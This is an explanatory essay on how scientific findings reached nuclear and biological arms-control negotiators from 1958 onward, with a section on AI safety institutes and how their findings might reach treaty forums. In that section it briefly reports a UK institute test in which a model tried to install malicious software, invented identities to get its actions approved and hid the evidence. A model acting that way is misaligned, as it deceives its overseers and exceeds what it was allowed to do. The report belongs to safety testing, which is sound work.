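# How Scientific Advice Has Reached Arms-Control Negotiators, and Which Routes Could Carry AI Safety Findings

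## How a government's negotiators get scientific advice

Arms control limits weapons by agreement between states, mostly through treaties that diplomats negotiate. Many clauses depend on technical facts that diplomats rarely know first-hand, such as how small a nuclear explosion a seismometer can detect, which chemicals have hardly any use except as weapons, and how fast a vaccine plant could switch to growing a pathogen. Since 1958 governments have tried several ways of bringing such knowledge to their negotiators. They have called conferences of scientists, founded a specialised agency, set up international expert groups and standing advisory boards, and drawn advisers from weapons laboratories and from defence science laboratories, which study weapons to defend against them.

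A treaty forum is any meeting or body in which states negotiate, review or apply a weapons treaty. A government sends a delegation there, which may say and accept only what its capital's written instructions allow. Before the capital sends these instructions, the ministries with a stake in the matter have to agree on a common position, a process that officials call interagency clearance. A technical adviser is a specialist who serves on the delegation or supports it but cannot commit the government. A working paper is a document that a state submits to the forum in its own name. Verification means the methods by which parties check that the others are keeping the treaty.

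### The treaties

Nuclear test-ban treaties restrict the explosions that states use to develop and test their warheads. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in Geneva in 1958, and in 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Two US–Soviet treaties of the 1970s capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear test, but it has never entered into force because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

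The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires states that own them to destroy them. Inspectors from a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, visit both military sites and ordinary chemical plants.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is older, dating from 1972. Its parties promise not to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes, but it has no inspectors or system of verification. In 2022 its members set up a Working Group to strengthen it, including on compliance and verification, and delegations in Geneva are still drafting the group's report.

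### One seismic fact, from the instrument to a draft treaty

The US papers of March 1961 are complete enough to trace a technical fact through most of the steps to a treaty. The Kennedy administration was about to resume the Geneva test-ban talks. An earthquake and an underground explosion can look alike on a seismograph, so each year some tremors on Soviet territory would remain suspicious unless someone inspected the sites. The number of inspections the Americans needed therefore depended at least partly on the number of tremors.

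Scientists have to write such a fact down before anyone can use it, and the laboratory, or the ministry that owns it, can withhold the report, most obviously because it relies on secret data. Legislators can also stop the research behind a report. The Americans wanted a joint programme of nuclear explosions to improve seismic detection, and they were ready to let Soviet inspectors examine the devices. The State Department's cable of instructions to the delegation, *Nusup 1083 to Geneva, March 15* (1961), made that offer subject to authorisation by Congress.

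Edmund Gullion then asked the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, to approve the delegation's instructions (*Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the U.S. Disarmament Administration*). His staff had drafted them to match decisions of the president and of the Committee of Principals, the group of agency heads who settled test-ban policy. The Defense Department agreed to them, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, did not. Its staff opposed a ceiling of 20 inspections a year, wanted the seismic research to begin before anyone signed a treaty, and did not want the treaty's Control Commission to be able to change the first stage of the monitoring system. Gullion answered that the president had already approved the inspection formula, and he called the third point "entirely a political matter". Rusk signed the same day.

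So the most technically knowledgeable agency involved could object in writing and still be overruled. Its reasons are hard to judge from this record, since Gullion summarised them while arguing against them. He also relied on the State Department's "primary responsibility" for the points in dispute, which is an argument about who decides and doesn't address the seismology.

In the instructions the tremors became a quota. The delegation was to open with the existing American demand, which included a flat figure of 20 inspections a year, against a Soviet offer of three. If that failed, it could fall back on a sliding scale. Each of the three original parties would accept at least 10 inspections a year. Once instruments had located more than 50 eligible events above magnitude 4.75 on a party's territory in one year, every further five events would add one inspection, up to a maximum of 20. For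 E events, where E is at least 50, the quota is

N = 10 + (E − 50)/5, rounded down, and never more than 20.

A year with 75 such events would bring 15 inspections, and a year with 100 would bring 20, the ceiling. In a year with 150, the formula would have given 30 without the ceiling, and the Atomic Energy Commission's staff objected to this gap. The count of tremors is a scientific quantity, but the floor of 10 and the ceiling of 20 look much more like bargaining figures. Under the cable's instructions, the delegation was to back its opening figure with "appropriate technical argumentation", that is, to find arguments for a number already chosen.

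Elsewhere, the same cable treated scientific uncertainty more carefully. A technical working group had estimated how well instruments could detect tests at high altitude and in space. Washington wanted further research to confirm those estimates, and it was studying whether the treaty text would release the parties from their obligation if the system performed worse than the experts expected.

A head of delegation has some freedom at this stage. The delegation was to present the sliding scale only "at discretion", so it could have withheld it. It could not choose the wording, which Washington was to send in a separate telegram. The US system still works in much this way. Under the State Department's *Guidelines for Concluding International Agreements* (2025), negotiators send any change to a draft, and any counterproposal, back to the department and wait for instructions, and nobody signs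 without written authority. In long negotiations, guidance accumulates. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 310* (1988), written for the tenth round of the nuclear and space talks with the Soviet Union, left earlier guidance in force except where it made changes.

Other governments have their own clearance processes. In the Soviet Union, a senior body known as the Big Five made decisions and another, known as the Little Five, coordinated. *Russian Military Role in US Russian Arms Control* (2024), from the US research organisation CNA, found no comparable process devoted to arms control in Russia today, though the foreign ministry still leads delegations. A technical fact cleared by one government therefore also has to go through another government's process, which the first may know little about.

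A delegation needs someone who can defend technical facts in the negotiating room. *Laboratory and arms control*, a Cold War paper by May, Brown, Nordyke and colleagues, describes how staff of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, often served as members or advisers of US delegations, supplying technical information and making the technical arguments. Such an adviser can be very useful yet have little power, because the head of delegation decides whether the adviser speaks, and the delegation's instructions limit what the adviser may concede.

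A state that wants its point to stay on record after the meeting can submit a working paper. CBW Events' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*, an online catalogue of the meetings' documents, lists these papers by the country that submitted them. At the August 2025 session, Russia submitted a paper on how the convention should review scientific developments, and Chile submitted one on strengthening measures in the same field. Because a working paper represents the state's position, the foreign ministry can refuse to send it or remove parts it dislikes. Other delegations can also ignore it.

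Agreeing on wording is the last step, and the one that the most people can block. In 1961 the United States first had to agree on a joint position with Britain. The chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, presented it on 21 March, and the two governments tabled a draft treaty on 18 April. The Soviet Union did not accept it, and the 1963 treaty contained no inspection quota because it did not cover underground tests. Drafters in the BWC Working Group mark progress by colour. CBW Events explained in *WG9* (2026) that yellow text has been agreed in informal talks and green text in the formal proceedings, and that the August 2026 session had trouble turning yellow text green. BWC meetings customarily decide by consensus, so one delegation can stop a sentence from turning green. CBW Events reported in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that the session ended with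 only a brief procedural report. The seventh revision of the draft followed six days later. The group's deadline is December 2026. Even agreed wording can fail at home, because an American treaty needs the Senate's consent before the president can ratify it.

### AI safety institutes and their findings

Since 2023 several governments have created a new kind of scientific body, the AI safety institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. This work bears on some of these treaties. Some of the institutes, including the two best known, have since changed their names.

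Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In February 2025 the science ministry (DSIT) renamed it the AI Security Institute. The ministry's release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put AI's potential help with chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the institute would study. The government has since broken up the ministry and assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 22 July 2026). In October 2026, AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported a further £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate national AI Biosecurity Lab.

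The American counterpart sits in the Commerce Department. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. AP reported that it had no permanent head and no longer published its research. Two former officials told AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also lacks a secure legal footing. A bill to write it into law had passed only a House committee by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

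A finding here means the result of a test or study together with its method and its uncertainty. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, from August 2026, describes how the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions in a model's public version and set it hard tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. In one recent test, a model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and then tried to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour. The institute passes its findings to the developer and has no power to approve or ban a model.

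For a weapons treaty, the more telling findings concern uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. To measure it, researchers would give comparable groups the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. The result would apply only to the version of the model tested, with its safeguards on or off as in the test, and to people of similar skill. Without those conditions, nobody could defend the number in negotiations, just as "20 inspections" means little without the seismic magnitude at which counting starts.

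Unlike tremors, AI models belong to companies. The British institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, an October 2026 article in The Indian Express, referred to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The institute had also written that no organisation outside the United States had access to one Anthropic model. An outside body can thus prevent an AI finding by blocking testers' access to the model. Developers may also replace a model several times while a treaty forum works on a single report.

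### Why the institutes stand outside the usual route

Scientific advice usually reaches a delegation through the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and whichever department owns the weapons or defence laboratories. The BWC Working Group's *List of participants* (2025), for that year's August session, shows this pattern. Britain sent 14 people: eight from the Foreign Office and its Geneva mission, three from the Ministry of Defence, and three from the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Of the 11 Americans, eight came from the State Department. The others were a military adviser from the Joint Staff, a health attaché, and a science adviser from the Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Neither team included anyone from an AI institute, the British science ministry or the Commerce Department.

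Rules account for part of this. The eCFR's *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), a US regulation, requires agencies that negotiate agreements to coordinate with the secretary of state, and it gives them no authority to negotiate. Under the Commerce Department's own standing order, the State Department approves such negotiations. Neither CAISI nor a weapons laboratory could therefore take a finding to Geneva on its own. But the laboratories have a parent department that has long taken part in clearance, and people whose job includes briefing delegations. The AI institutes were set up in ministries concerned with science, industry and technical standards, and their regular readers are the companies whose models they test.

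However, governments choose delegates from particular ministries more by habit than by rule. At the same session, Brazil and Ghana sent officials from their science ministries, and two members of the South African delegation came from the trade department's non-proliferation office. The list of delegates also doesn't show who wrote the briefing papers. The British institute has a partnership with Dstl to assess the risks of advanced AI, so its results could have reached Geneva through a Dstl adviser without the institute appearing on the list.

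The recent moves may bring the British institute and the American centre closer to the officials who settle negotiators' instructions, because the Cabinet Office and the White House both coordinate other ministries. But the British government explained its move by citing AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service, and did not mention treaties. Closeness also makes it easier for the officials who clear a document to stop it. In the American case, critics told AP they feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings.

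A conference of scientists, a disarmament agency, a weapons laboratory, a defence science laboratory, an expert group and an advisory board each put the technical work in different hands and gave different people the power to block it. To carry an AI institute's findings into a treaty forum, one of these older routes would have to convey the method and uncertainty along with the result, get past ministries in which the institutes have no permanent say, and deliver the findings while the model in question is still in use.

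## 1958–1960: the Geneva experts' conference on detecting nuclear tests

Governments tried the first of these routes, a conference of scientists, in the summer of 1958. Since 1946 the United States had insisted on a working system of inspection before it would sign any arms-control agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the weapons first. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that by 1957 both sides were looking for a smaller first step and suggested a ban on testing. Such a ban looked fairly easy to police. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed many of the participants, recount in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966) that witnesses before a US Senate subcommittee thought 10 to 25 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union would be enough. But one leading seismologist warned that even 100 might miss some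 explosions of two kilotons or more.

### Scientists before diplomats

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. The United States was about to start a series of its own. President Eisenhower replied with a letter repeating an earlier suggestion that technical experts from both sides meet to discuss controls. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, apparently drafted the letter himself and thought the Soviet government very unlikely to accept.

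The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused. He wrote on 22 April that experts could not help with disarmament until governments had agreed, and that studying controls would only cause delay. Eisenhower answered on 28 April that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". He argued that if the experts settled practical matters first, a treaty could begin to operate soon after ratification. Khrushchev's objection had some merit, because how many foreign inspectors a country admits is largely a political question. But the Americans would not sign a ban without a way to detect cheating, and nobody had yet worked out in detail what that would take.

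On 9 May Khrushchev accepted the American offer of technical talks, to the surprise of most officials in Washington. The State Department had drafted the letter of 28 April without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, because technical talks had been part of the American position since 1957. The administration had no agreed plan for what to do if the experts succeeded. The Soviet government insisted that an agreed report would commit both sides to stop testing, and the American government denied it.

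### A balanced team with no threshold

Dulles told reporters on 10 June that the American experts had "complete authority" to treat their task as purely scientific, and that he did not expect them to need political guidance. In its terms of reference, the State Department asked the experts only to analyse each detection method and outline possible systems. The Americans wanted listening posts in China, but the United States did not recognise its Communist government, so a political condition required the experts to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming the country.

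They lacked a threshold, the smallest explosion that the system had to detect. Any system would miss tests below some size, and how much secret testing the United States could tolerate was a military and political judgement. Several scientists urged the administration to choose a figure, but it left the choice to the team in Geneva. Senior officials had spent little time on the subject. In April Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had chaired a government panel on a test ban, presented the panel's findings to the National Security Council. The council spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and about five on detection.

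The White House chose the three American members partly for their opinions on a test ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who led the team, had a reputation for neutrality. Robert Bacher, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, leaned towards a ban. Ernest Lawrence, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, opposed one. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had first wanted Edward Teller, a more outspoken opponent, but gave way when others resisted. Jacobson and Stein take this balance as a sign that officials knew the scientists' personal views could affect the result. If so, Dulles's public description of the task was too simple. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference, though other Livermore scientists on the team kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

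The Soviet government made no such separation. Its team included Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he did much to decide the Eastern position. The American team had three fairly junior State Department advisers.

### From 650 posts to 170

The conference opened on 1 July 1958 with experts from four Western and four Eastern countries. They examined four ways of detecting a nuclear explosion: recording pressure waves in air and water, picking up its radio signal, collecting radioactive debris, and recording seismic waves. Herbert Scoville, who advised the American team, recalled in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (later released by the CIA) that the Soviet scientists tended to argue from theory that detection was easy, while the Americans answered with measurements. When the Soviets claimed long ranges for the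 acoustic method, three Western scientists spent a night analysing more than 200 recordings of past tests and calculated much shorter ranges. The Soviets accepted these with minor changes.

Agreeing on how to collect debris was harder because the West wanted to use aircraft. The Soviets, probably fearing espionage, resisted for weeks before agreeing that a country's own planes could sample the air over its territory with foreign observers on board. The Americans referred the wording of this compromise to Washington, the only time they did so.

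Seismic waves were the only means of detecting a test deep underground. The best clue for telling an explosion from an earthquake was the first motion of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so every seismograph should register a push first, whereas an earthquake usually produces a pull in some directions. But the evidence on explosions came from a single American test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton shot in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Most of the stations that recorded it were within about 650 miles. The most distant, about 2,350 miles away in Alaska, recorded a trace that barely stood out from the background noise, and its staff had known the test was coming.

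The head of the Soviet team, the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, proposed 100 to 110 control posts, with existing seismic stations helping to detect underground tests. By Western estimates, the posts alone would identify only 5 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50 per cent of five-kiloton ones and 90 per cent of 20-kiloton ones. The Western scientists did not trust stations run entirely by the suspected country's own staff, who could make a push look like a pull on the seismic record by switching a few wires. Two young Americans, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, then designed a network that would identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions, with five posts required to observe the first motion of each. The network needed about 650 posts, and Fedorov made clear that his government would not accept that many.

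On 5 August the British physicist William Penney presented a third network, which the West had designed around five kilotons, with about 170 land posts and several ships. It would recognise as natural about 90 per cent of continental earthquakes equivalent in strength to five kilotons, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton. According to Scoville, the Soviet design for the same task had 130 posts, and the Soviets accepted the Western figure, by then 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, shortly before the conference ended. The network had shrunk by almost three-quarters since the Brown and Latter design, mainly because the experts now promised to detect only larger explosions.

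Fisk suggested a report listing all three networks with their strengths and limits, which would have left the choice to governments, but Fedorov would accept only one network. Fisk spent six days asking Washington whether the compromise network was an acceptable risk and got no assurance. The two sides agreed on that network anyway on 11 August. Ten days later the conference announced that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". The experts also estimated in their report that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like underground explosions of about five kilotons, and they provided for inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on 31 October.

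### Hardtack II and the reopened report

In September and October 1958, just before those negotiations began, the United States ran the Hardtack II test series in Nevada. Barth counts seven underground explosions in the series, while Jacobson and Stein count eight. Two of them, Logan (five kilotons, 16 October) and Blanca (about 20 kilotons, 30 October), gave enough data to test the experts' conclusions.

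Seismologists measure the strength of a seismic signal by its magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times as large. They had put Rainier at 4.25 by averaging the readings of the stations that recorded it, leaving out three at similar distances that recorded nothing. Seventeen stations recorded the new shots, Blanca and Logan. The seven that had also recorded Rainier averaged 5.0 for Blanca and 4.6 for Logan, while all 17 averaged 4.8 and 4.4. Those seven evidently read high, so the analysts lowered Rainier's magnitude to about 4.06.

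A correction of 0.2 was well within the margin of error for a single event, which could reach 0.4. But small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so if a given explosion produced a weaker signal, many more earthquakes could be mistaken for it. The first motion was also weaker than the experts had assumed. To be sure of its direction, American scientists now wanted it to be three times as strong as the background noise, instead of twice. They concluded that the number of unidentified earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more would be at least ten times the 1958 estimate, or 200 to 1,000 a year. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who led the analysis, soon gave senators a range of 700 to 3,000.

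The scientists who first briefed the American and British negotiators, in late November, thought the new results were within experimental error, but opinion changed as more people in Washington studied them. Senior officials discussed the results on 30 December, as recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. A working group of seismologists had concluded that what the experts had said about five-kiloton explosions was closer to the truth for explosions of about 20 kilotons. Fisk told the meeting that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, though further tests could move the estimates either way. He also explained that the change mostly affected the ability to tell explosions from earthquakes, and that the ability to detect underground explosions had changed little.

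The officials agreed that they had to reopen the report. At the same meeting, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, asked how airtight a control system had to be. Fisk had needed an answer to that question in August, before he accepted 170 posts.

They decided to give the data to the Soviet delegation first and to the American public a day later, accepting the risk of a leak in between. The chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, thought the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably then accept the figures. Instead, they refused to consider the data until November 1959.

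The president's science advisers thought a well-designed combination of measures could restore the network's original capability or even improve on it. They suggested putting 100 seismographs at each post instead of ten, which might triple the signal-to-noise ratio, or filling the gaps with small unmanned stations 100 to 150 kilometres apart. Before the Americans could discuss repairs with the Soviets, they had to persuade them that there was a problem.

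### Technical Working Group 2

Scientists from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December 1959 as Technical Working Group 2. Fisk, Fedorov and Penney again led their teams. Diplomats had spent three weeks negotiating the terms of reference, and the compromise text did not mention the new data. The Americans had instructions to update the estimates. Jacobson and Stein infer from the Soviet team's behavior that it had instructions to reject any joint finding that made detection look harder than it had in 1958.

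The scientists argued first about the seismograph. The Americans had recorded Hardtack II with the Benioff, which they considered the best instrument available for this kind of wave. The Soviets replied that it did not match the specification in the 1958 report, so the data were irrelevant. In the second week both sides discovered that the Russian and English texts of the report differed on this point. The only American at the 1958 conference who was fluent in Russian had left before the drafters finished. The Americans had an instrument made to match the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December, beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the instrument made to the Soviet reading recorded the first motion much less clearly. The Soviet scientists did not change their position. One earthquake is little evidence, but the experiment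 tested their objection directly, and they could have proposed repeating it.

The next dispute was over which readings to count. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to drop two stations in southern California whose readings were far lower than the others. He also excluded every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, where he considered magnitude readings unreliable. This raised the average magnitude of Blanca from 4.8, the American figure, to 5.1. Romney said there was no seismological reason for the exclusions, and the American statistician John Tukey attacked the method. Excluding a faulty station can be good practice, but Riznichenko's exclusions made detection look easier, and he proposed them after everyone had seen the readings.

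From their chosen data, each side fitted a formula for the magnitude M that an explosion of Y kilotons would produce. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so the arithmetic is simple:

| | US fit | Soviet fit |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y |
| Magnitude at 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| Magnitude at 10 kilotons | 4.65 | 4.87 |
| Earthquakes a year above the 1-kiloton magnitude, worldwide | 25,000 | 3,000 |

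The two formulas differ by 0.55 at one kiloton and 0.22 at ten, and would agree at about 45 kilotons, a larger yield than any explosion in the data. They therefore differ most for small tests, which were the hardest to detect. Neither fits Rainier very well. For its yield of 1.7 kilotons they give 3.88 and 4.35, while the Americans' revised measurement was 4.06.

Seismologists commonly find that earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. A gap of 0.55 would then change the count by a factor of about 3.5, reducing 25,000 to about 7,000. That is close to the 7,400 that the Soviets first proposed, according to Barth. They lowered their figure to 3,000 in their final report, so the difference between the formulas probably explains only part of the final disagreement. The 1958 experts had estimated 10,000.

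The rest must come from the counts of small earthquakes, or from how each side converted between magnitude scales. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the American team, told Congress in 1960 that good counts existed only for California and New Zealand. He thought the uncertainty in extending those counts to the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the change caused by the Hardtack data. Many American scientists came to believe that the number of inspections was essentially a political matter, as the Soviet government had said all along.

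### The big hole

Most of the Americans worried less about the formulas than about a theory that Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, had worked out around the end of 1958. Teller had asked scientists there and at Livermore to look for ways of cheating the Geneva network. Latter calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would press on the walls so gently that the surrounding rock would stay elastic, which could weaken the seismic signal by as much as 300 times. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, this would lower the magnitude by about 2.5. Under the American formula, a 300-kiloton explosion would normally have a magnitude of about 6.1, but in such a cavity it would produce the signal of an ordinary one-kiloton explosion.

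Bethe had presented a paper at the 1958 conference arguing that such muffling was impossible. He now accepted Latter's theory and, although he supported a test ban, joined Latter in presenting it to the working group. The British had set off small TNT charges in cavities, and their results tended to confirm the theory. It made cheating possible in principle, but the working group never discussed whether secretly digging a cavity of the necessary size was practical, even though the American team had brought an expert on the underground caverns oil companies use for storage.

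Accounts of the Soviet response differ. Barth quotes early Soviet counter-arguments, including a claim that a cavity might strengthen the signal, and concludes that the Soviets rejected the theory as speculation. Jacobson and Stein write that after informal meetings the Soviets conceded the calculations but denied there was proof that the method would work in practice. Khrushchev acknowledged in January 1960 that it might be possible to camouflage some underground explosions.

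Secrecy also distorted the American debate. The government kept Latter's paper classified until October 1959 and did not release it until 22 December, after the working group had gone home. Politicians and scientists who feared the big hole had to argue in public from the Hardtack data, and supporters of a ban could not answer the big-hole objection because they had never heard it.

### How the scientists divided

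The working group ended without a common assessment. It produced a short procedural report with four annexes, one listing improvements to instruments and techniques that all three teams accepted, and three giving their separate views. The teams also disagreed on rules for deciding which events inspectors could visit. The Americans calculated that the Soviet rules would have classed the underground nuclear tests Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov complained that most recorded events would remain suspicious under the American rules, and the Americans acknowledged this. He said that scientists should help their political officers to identify suspicious events, and Fisk replied that "science is not the servant of political expediency".

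A Stanford Research Institute study during Hardtack II also suggested that inspectors would have little chance of finding radioactive debris from a secret underground test. After the Rainier test, investigators who knew exactly where to look had needed more than two months to find any. The American delegation had permission to raise or withhold this problem, and raised it without stressing it because it wanted to keep attention on the seismic data and the cavity theory.

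Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, blamed the failure on specious Soviet arguments. Barth thinks the data were uncertain enough to support both interpretations, and he found nothing in the official records to show that the Soviet scientists did not believe what they said. He also observes that every scientist's position matched his nationality. The Americans are the clearest example, since Bethe and Latter disagreed about a ban but defended the same data and theory. The British fit the pattern less neatly, backing most of the American conclusions but not the American figures for magnitude and equivalent earthquakes. Their government badly wanted a treaty, though, so their position may also have reflected national interest.

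### Did the 1958 report help?

On one reading, the 1958 report made serious negotiation possible, and the main evidence is how far the Soviets moved to reach agreement on it. In April 1958 Khrushchev had accepted controls only in general terms, but by August his experts had agreed to numbers of posts and staff. Scoville counted three Soviet political concessions: sampling flights with foreign observers, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each, and on-site inspection in principle. He also judged that, if a treaty safeguarded inspection, the network would deter any country from a secret test, at least above one kiloton. He had taken part in the work and apparently wrote before he knew of the Hardtack results. Those results weakened his case for the network but not his list of concessions. By the end of 1959 the diplomats had agreed on a preamble, 17 articles and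 an annex, which was more progress than any arms-control negotiation had made since the Second World War.

The opposite view is that the experts set the number of control posts before they knew enough to choose one. For the next three years negotiators treated 170 to 180 posts as settled, although the seismic evidence rested on one explosion and no government had told the Western scientists what size of test they had to detect. The Americans needed Soviet consent, not just new findings, to correct the report, and a correction probably meant that the Soviet government would have to accept more foreign inspectors.

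The report seems to have done more good than harm by helping to start negotiations, but its seismic conclusions were premature. Fisk's version with three networks might have avoided much of the trouble. If the experts had listed a range of networks, each with the smallest explosion it could identify, new data would have changed those estimates without contradicting an agreed recommendation. But the Soviets had refused that version, and even a better report would not have settled the dispute over inspections on Soviet soil. Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and governments organised joint seismic trials only later.

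The Americans had also been too pessimistic about the number of Soviet earthquakes, which they had extrapolated from records for 1932 and 1936. By 1962, with more and newer data, they had cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and above magnitude 4.00 from about 600 to 170. If every earthquake above 4.75 had counted, the sliding scale that Washington drafted in March 1961 would have allowed 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union under the old estimate and 10 under the new one.

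## 1961–1999: the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The scientists of 1958 went home after one summer, and when new data undermined their report, officials in Washington had to assemble other groups to assess the effect. During his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy charged that the government had fewer than 100 people studying disarmament, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986). That September, the Eisenhower administration gathered the State Department's specialists into a US Disarmament Administration, the office that sent Rusk the negotiating instructions of March 1961. James Goodby writes in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that its staff were experienced diplomats but that the department had no first-class team of scientists to work with them.

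On 26 September 1961 Kennedy signed an act that moved this office into a new body, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Goodby joined its staff and worked on the test-ban talks until 1963.

### The agency's legal powers

The US Congress's *Arms Control and Disarmament Act* (1961) made the agency's director "principal adviser" on arms control to both the secretary of state and the president. It also gave the director primary responsibility for arms control within the government, under the secretary's direction. So a director who disagreed with the secretary could advise the president directly, but could negotiate only as the secretary wished. In his *Remarks in New York City* at the signing, Kennedy gave the first director, William Foster, the rank of an under secretary of state.

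The act also let the president set up a procedure for disputes. If the agency could not settle a major disagreement with the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, the director's recommendation could go to the president. In March 1961 Rusk had settled such a dispute within a day, based on a memorandum from his own side.

Congress made the agency responsible for preparing and managing American participation in arms-control talks, including support for the delegations. It also told the director to build a body of knowledge about disarmament. The agency could do its own research, pay universities and companies for studies, and coordinate other departments' work. The permitted subjects included the detection of nuclear tests, chemical and bacteriological weapons, inspection, and the training of technicians to run future control systems.

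The director could hire scientists or borrow them from other departments, which had to protect the borrowed employees' rank and prospects. Outside consultants could work for up to 100 days a year. But the scientists needed secret data on nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Commission decided who could see it. The commission first had to be satisfied with each person and with the agency's security rules. The agency therefore depended on a commission that had good reason to oppose some of its proposals.

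The president appointed a General Advisory Committee of up to 15 members with the Senate's consent. It had to meet at least twice a year, and it advised the president, the secretary of state and the agency's director. One early member was Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary who had told Congress that the agency might become known as "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Michael Krepon, who worked at the agency in the late 1970s, quotes the remark in *ACDA* and thinks the government chose Lovett to reassure sceptics. The National Archives' *Records of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* lists Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, as a member from 1962 to 1969.

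The law professor David Koplow, in *Arms Control and Disarmament Act (1961) and Amendments*, puts the agency's usual staff at 200 to 300. A 1989 paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, put the permanent staff at under 200 (Lind, *The State Department and Arms Control*). By either estimate, the agency was tiny compared with the departments with which it had to agree on a position.

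### Drafting the limited test ban

In the summer of 1962 the agency drafted two test-ban treaties. One banned all nuclear tests. The other banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where Western officials thought existing types of sensor could detect violations. The second treaty therefore needed no inspections on Soviet soil.

Jacob Beam, a specialist on the Soviet Union who headed the agency's International Relations Bureau, took charge of the limited draft. Alan Neidle, a lawyer in the general counsel's office, wrote most of it and consulted Goodby and other colleagues. On 4 July Goodby handed a preliminary version to Peter Wilkinson at the British embassy, who sent it to London the same day. The British believed that the Soviet government would accept a limited treaty only if it was very simple, and the drafters in Washington came to agree.

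The agency then took both drafts to the Committee of Principals. Its members spent most of their time on the inspection procedures in the comprehensive draft and approved the limited one with little discussion. On 27 August the American and British delegations in Geneva presented both drafts and declared that they preferred the comprehensive treaty but could accept either. The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both.

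The agency's Science and Technology Bureau, under the Cornell chemist Franklin Long, took part in the consultations with the British. Goodby does not credit the bureau with any particular clause of the limited treaty, and its work probably mattered more for the comprehensive draft. According to the physicist Pierce Corden, the American proposal of 1962 required seismic stations on Soviet territory and inspections of suspicious events, so somebody had to work out what the stations and inspections would each detect. Long also had to defend the policy at home. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1962), the record of a hearing that opened three weeks after the drafts were tabled, lists him as a witness alongside Foster, Rusk and a senior Pentagon official.

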